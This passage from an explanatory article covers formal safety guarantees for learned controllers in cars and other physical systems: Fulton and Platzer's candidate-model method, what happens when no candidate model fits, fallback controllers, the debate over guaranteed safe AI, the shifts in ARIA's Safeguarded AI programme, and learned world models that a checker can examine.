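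This review becomes more important as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann directs a British research programme, and in its plan, *Safeguarded AI*, she points out that when programs find and check most proofs, people still have to trust mainly the specifications and assumptions. She wants tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

A model that was right when the controller entered service can become wrong when the real system changes. For example, a road authority might add a cycle lane, a garage might fit different tyres, or a factory might connect a second machine to the buffer. The developer has to check the assumptions again and repeat the affected proofs. This is often less work than repeating a test programme, because an explicit model shows which proofs the change affects. The proof that conflicting traffic streams never get a green light at the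 same time has to be repeated if a turning lane is added, but not if traffic gets heavier.

Revalidation works only if somebody notices the change and knows it matters. A developer can help by listing each assumption with the measurement that supports it and the person responsible for it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, recommends that systems that act on a model of their surroundings log their assumptions about the state, the futures they predicted, the actions they blocked, and any updates or incidents. It considers existing safety standards a useful baseline but not sufficient for this.

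### Keeping several candidate models

When the road may be wet or dry, a controller can assume the worst throughout or find out as it drives. Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, give a method for finding out safely. The developer prepares a set of candidate models, each with its own equations of motion and its own proof. Each also has the two tests used in Justified Speculative Control, one for proposed actions and one for whether the motion matched the equations. At every decision the program takes three steps:

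1. Discard each model that does not fit what happened in the last interval.
2. Find the actions that all the remaining models permit.
3. Let the learned policy choose one of them.

Suppose there are two candidate models, one in which the car brakes at 5 m/s² and one in which it brakes at 3 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the car may at first accelerate only if the gap is at least 18.4 metres. If it then brakes hard and slows at 5 m/s², the program discards the 3 m/s² model because it no longer fits, and the required gap falls to 11.4 metres.

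Fulton and Platzer prove that the system never reaches an unsafe state if one of the candidate models is accurate. The accurate model always fits the observations, so the program never discards it. Every action the policy takes must therefore pass that model's test, and the model's proof applies throughout. A second version of the method chooses actions that distinguish the candidates. If such an action is always available and is allowed under every candidate, the probability that a wrong model remains approaches zero.

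The developer needs a good set of candidate models, which Fulton and Platzer's program can help produce. It can change a model and its proof together, for example by adding a disturbance to the equations or making a stationary obstacle move in a circle. It can also derive linear equations, a matching controller and a proof from recorded data. Developers normally do this before the system enters service because it takes too much computing time to do while driving.

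The new method was tested on simulated cruise control in which an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration relative to the one in front. Over 1,000 training episodes, the learner had no crashes, compared with 204 under Justified Speculative Control, and it earned more reward. The older method was at a disadvantage because it uses one model, which was usually wrong in this test, and lets the learner try anything once that model fails. The new method's candidate models included one with the correct factor, so the absence of crashes confirms the theorem but does not show how the method would perform on a road that no candidate describes.

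The unknown factor also stayed the same within each episode, whereas a real road can be dry for a kilometre and then wet. If the car brakes hard on the dry part, the program discards the wet-road model before the car reaches the wet part. In a second simulation, where a car crossed a junction and then met a pedestrian, Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of models at the start of each stage. A developer could do the same at regular intervals or whenever it rains, but the car would have to return to the larger gap each time.

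Even finding the right model may be harder on a real road. In the cruise-control test, the factor affected every acceleration, so gentle braking was enough to reveal it. A wet surface mainly limits the hardest braking and barely affects gentle braking. To learn whether it can brake at 5 m/s², the car has to brake that hard, which may surprise the driver behind.

### When no candidate fits

Fulton and Platzer's algorithm allows an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate model. If the observations contradict all the candidates, no models remain, and every action meets this condition. As written, the algorithm would therefore remove all restrictions when least is known about the system. Fulton and Platzer's theorem excludes this case by assuming an accurate model, so a developer who uses the method has to add a rule for it.

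The rule should at least stop the learner from experimenting. The fallback should also depend on as few assumptions as possible. A junction can switch to flashing red, which does not rely on detectors or traffic forecasts. The machine that feeds the parts buffer can stop. A following car can brake and increase its distance, since braking reduces the speed of a collision even when it cannot prevent one. If stopping is dangerous, as in the submarine reactor that Montana and colleagues studied, the developer has to design and justify a reduced mode of operation.

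A better fallback has its own proof under a model that covers more conditions. For cars, the learned controller's proof might assume braking of at least 5 m/s², and the fallback's proof only 3 m/s². This is a Simplex architecture, and Ammann likewise describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the three together. The learned controller must always leave the fallback enough room to stop. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, that means a gap of 16.7 metres plus the distance lost before the fallback takes over, even on a dry road. This removes most of the benefit of assuming better brakes.

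After such an event, someone should find out which assumption failed before the controller returns to normal operation, even if the readings look ordinary again.

### The dispute about guarantees

Researchers in AI safety disagree about how far guarantees of this kind can extend. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a specification of acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a checkable proof. The world model can be inexact, and it can include probabilities as well as ranges for quantities to which nobody can assign a probability.

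Proponents of formal verification argue that testing cannot rule out rare failures, especially when an adversary is looking for them. An explicit model, they say, at least lets several parties inspect the assumptions behind a safety claim. They also point out that engineers need not verify every possible system, because they can design systems to make proofs feasible.

Sceptics reply that mathematical proofs are about symbols, and that any model of the physical world is an approximation. They expect guarantees about rough models over short periods, but not strong guarantees about what a machine will do in the world. Some proposals depend on predicting whether a DNA sequence is harmful or a message will mislead its reader, which requires models of bodies and minds that science does not have. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by FAR.AI, calls the biology needed for one such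 proposal "wildly past the state of the art". Sceptics add that even a perfect model is of little use without accurate data on the starting conditions, and that someone still has to show that the installed machine matches the one described in the proof.

The two sides largely agree on that last point. Ammann lists it among the programme's open problems, because a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

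Sceptics and proponents of formal guarantees disagree less about vehicles and factories than about biology. An engineer can measure braking on many surfaces and choose a cautious lower limit, but has no comparable limit for the effect of a message on its readers. Sceptics generally accept that formal methods are useful for vehicles and spacecraft, as long as nobody presents the result as a promise that the vehicle will not crash. Proponents can reply that a controller tested only in simulation also depends on a model, and that an assessor may find a simulator's assumptions much harder to list than those of a short proof. The case for explicit models in physical control is therefore strong even if the sceptics are right about the limits of guarantees.

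### What the Safeguarded AI programme has shown

The largest attempt to put the proponents' approach into practice is a £59 million programme by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical systems, such as energy networks, under mathematical guarantees.

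ARIA has since changed direction twice. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said it had stopped a competition to develop specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon supply many of the necessary abilities. He also wanted to extend the programme's tools from controlling physical systems to software and hardware. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems and moved its main effort to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove that software and hardware are secure.

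ARIA does not give a failed proof about a physical system as a reason for the change, so the change is not evidence for the sceptics' strongest claim. But it does mean the programme will produce less evidence about physical control than ARIA originally planned. Ammann still includes energy, transport and industrial processes among later applications, and the programme runs until the end of 2027.

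The existing application projects continue to their scheduled end. One of them, at Oxford, concerns learned controllers for electric cars, heat pumps and batteries, which could help balance the electricity grid. The project aims to give grid operators confidence in adopting such controllers (University of Oxford, 2025). PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* says the lack of safety guarantees prevents industry from using these controllers. The two main results it lists are a training method that accounts for the network's limits and a study of data centres that adjust their power use to support the grid. Both may be useful, but the project does not describe either as a formal guarantee. According to ARIA, another team has interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes.

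The best practical evidence that Ammann cites comes from an older programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This shows that a proof about something as well defined as a program can hold in a physical machine, but not that a proof about a model of the weather or of other drivers would. Ammann also notes that the effort needed for such proofs has risen steeply with the size of the system, which is the problem she hopes AI will solve.

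### World models that a program learns

If people cannot write an accurate model, a program might learn one from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that an agent, while learning to act, should also build a model of its surroundings that a model checker can examine. The agent would also estimate how much the model's predictions differ from reality and rely on a proof only where that difference is small.

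This is still a research proposal. Delgrange says that current estimates of the difference are overly cautious and often assume that the data never change or that the learner has already explored every state. An improving policy breaks these assumptions because it starts to visit new states. His example is a delivery robot that has learned to use the main corridor of a warehouse and then finds a shortcut. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but its data do not include the forklift trucks that use it. The verifier can prevent a collision only if it detects that the model has too little data there and does not certify the route.

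*World Models in Pieces* (2026) certifies a model one transition at a time to identify the parts that the learner's behaviour reliably supports. An assessor could then accept a proof for the main corridor without accepting it for the shortcut.

A learned model stored in a network's weights is also harder to review than a hand-written one such as the junction net. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* lists auditing such implicit models as an open challenge and warns that a faulty or manipulated model can pass its errors to later systems through the training data it generates. Fulton and Platzer prefer models learned as equations, because engineers have to understand a model before they can tell what a proof about it covers.
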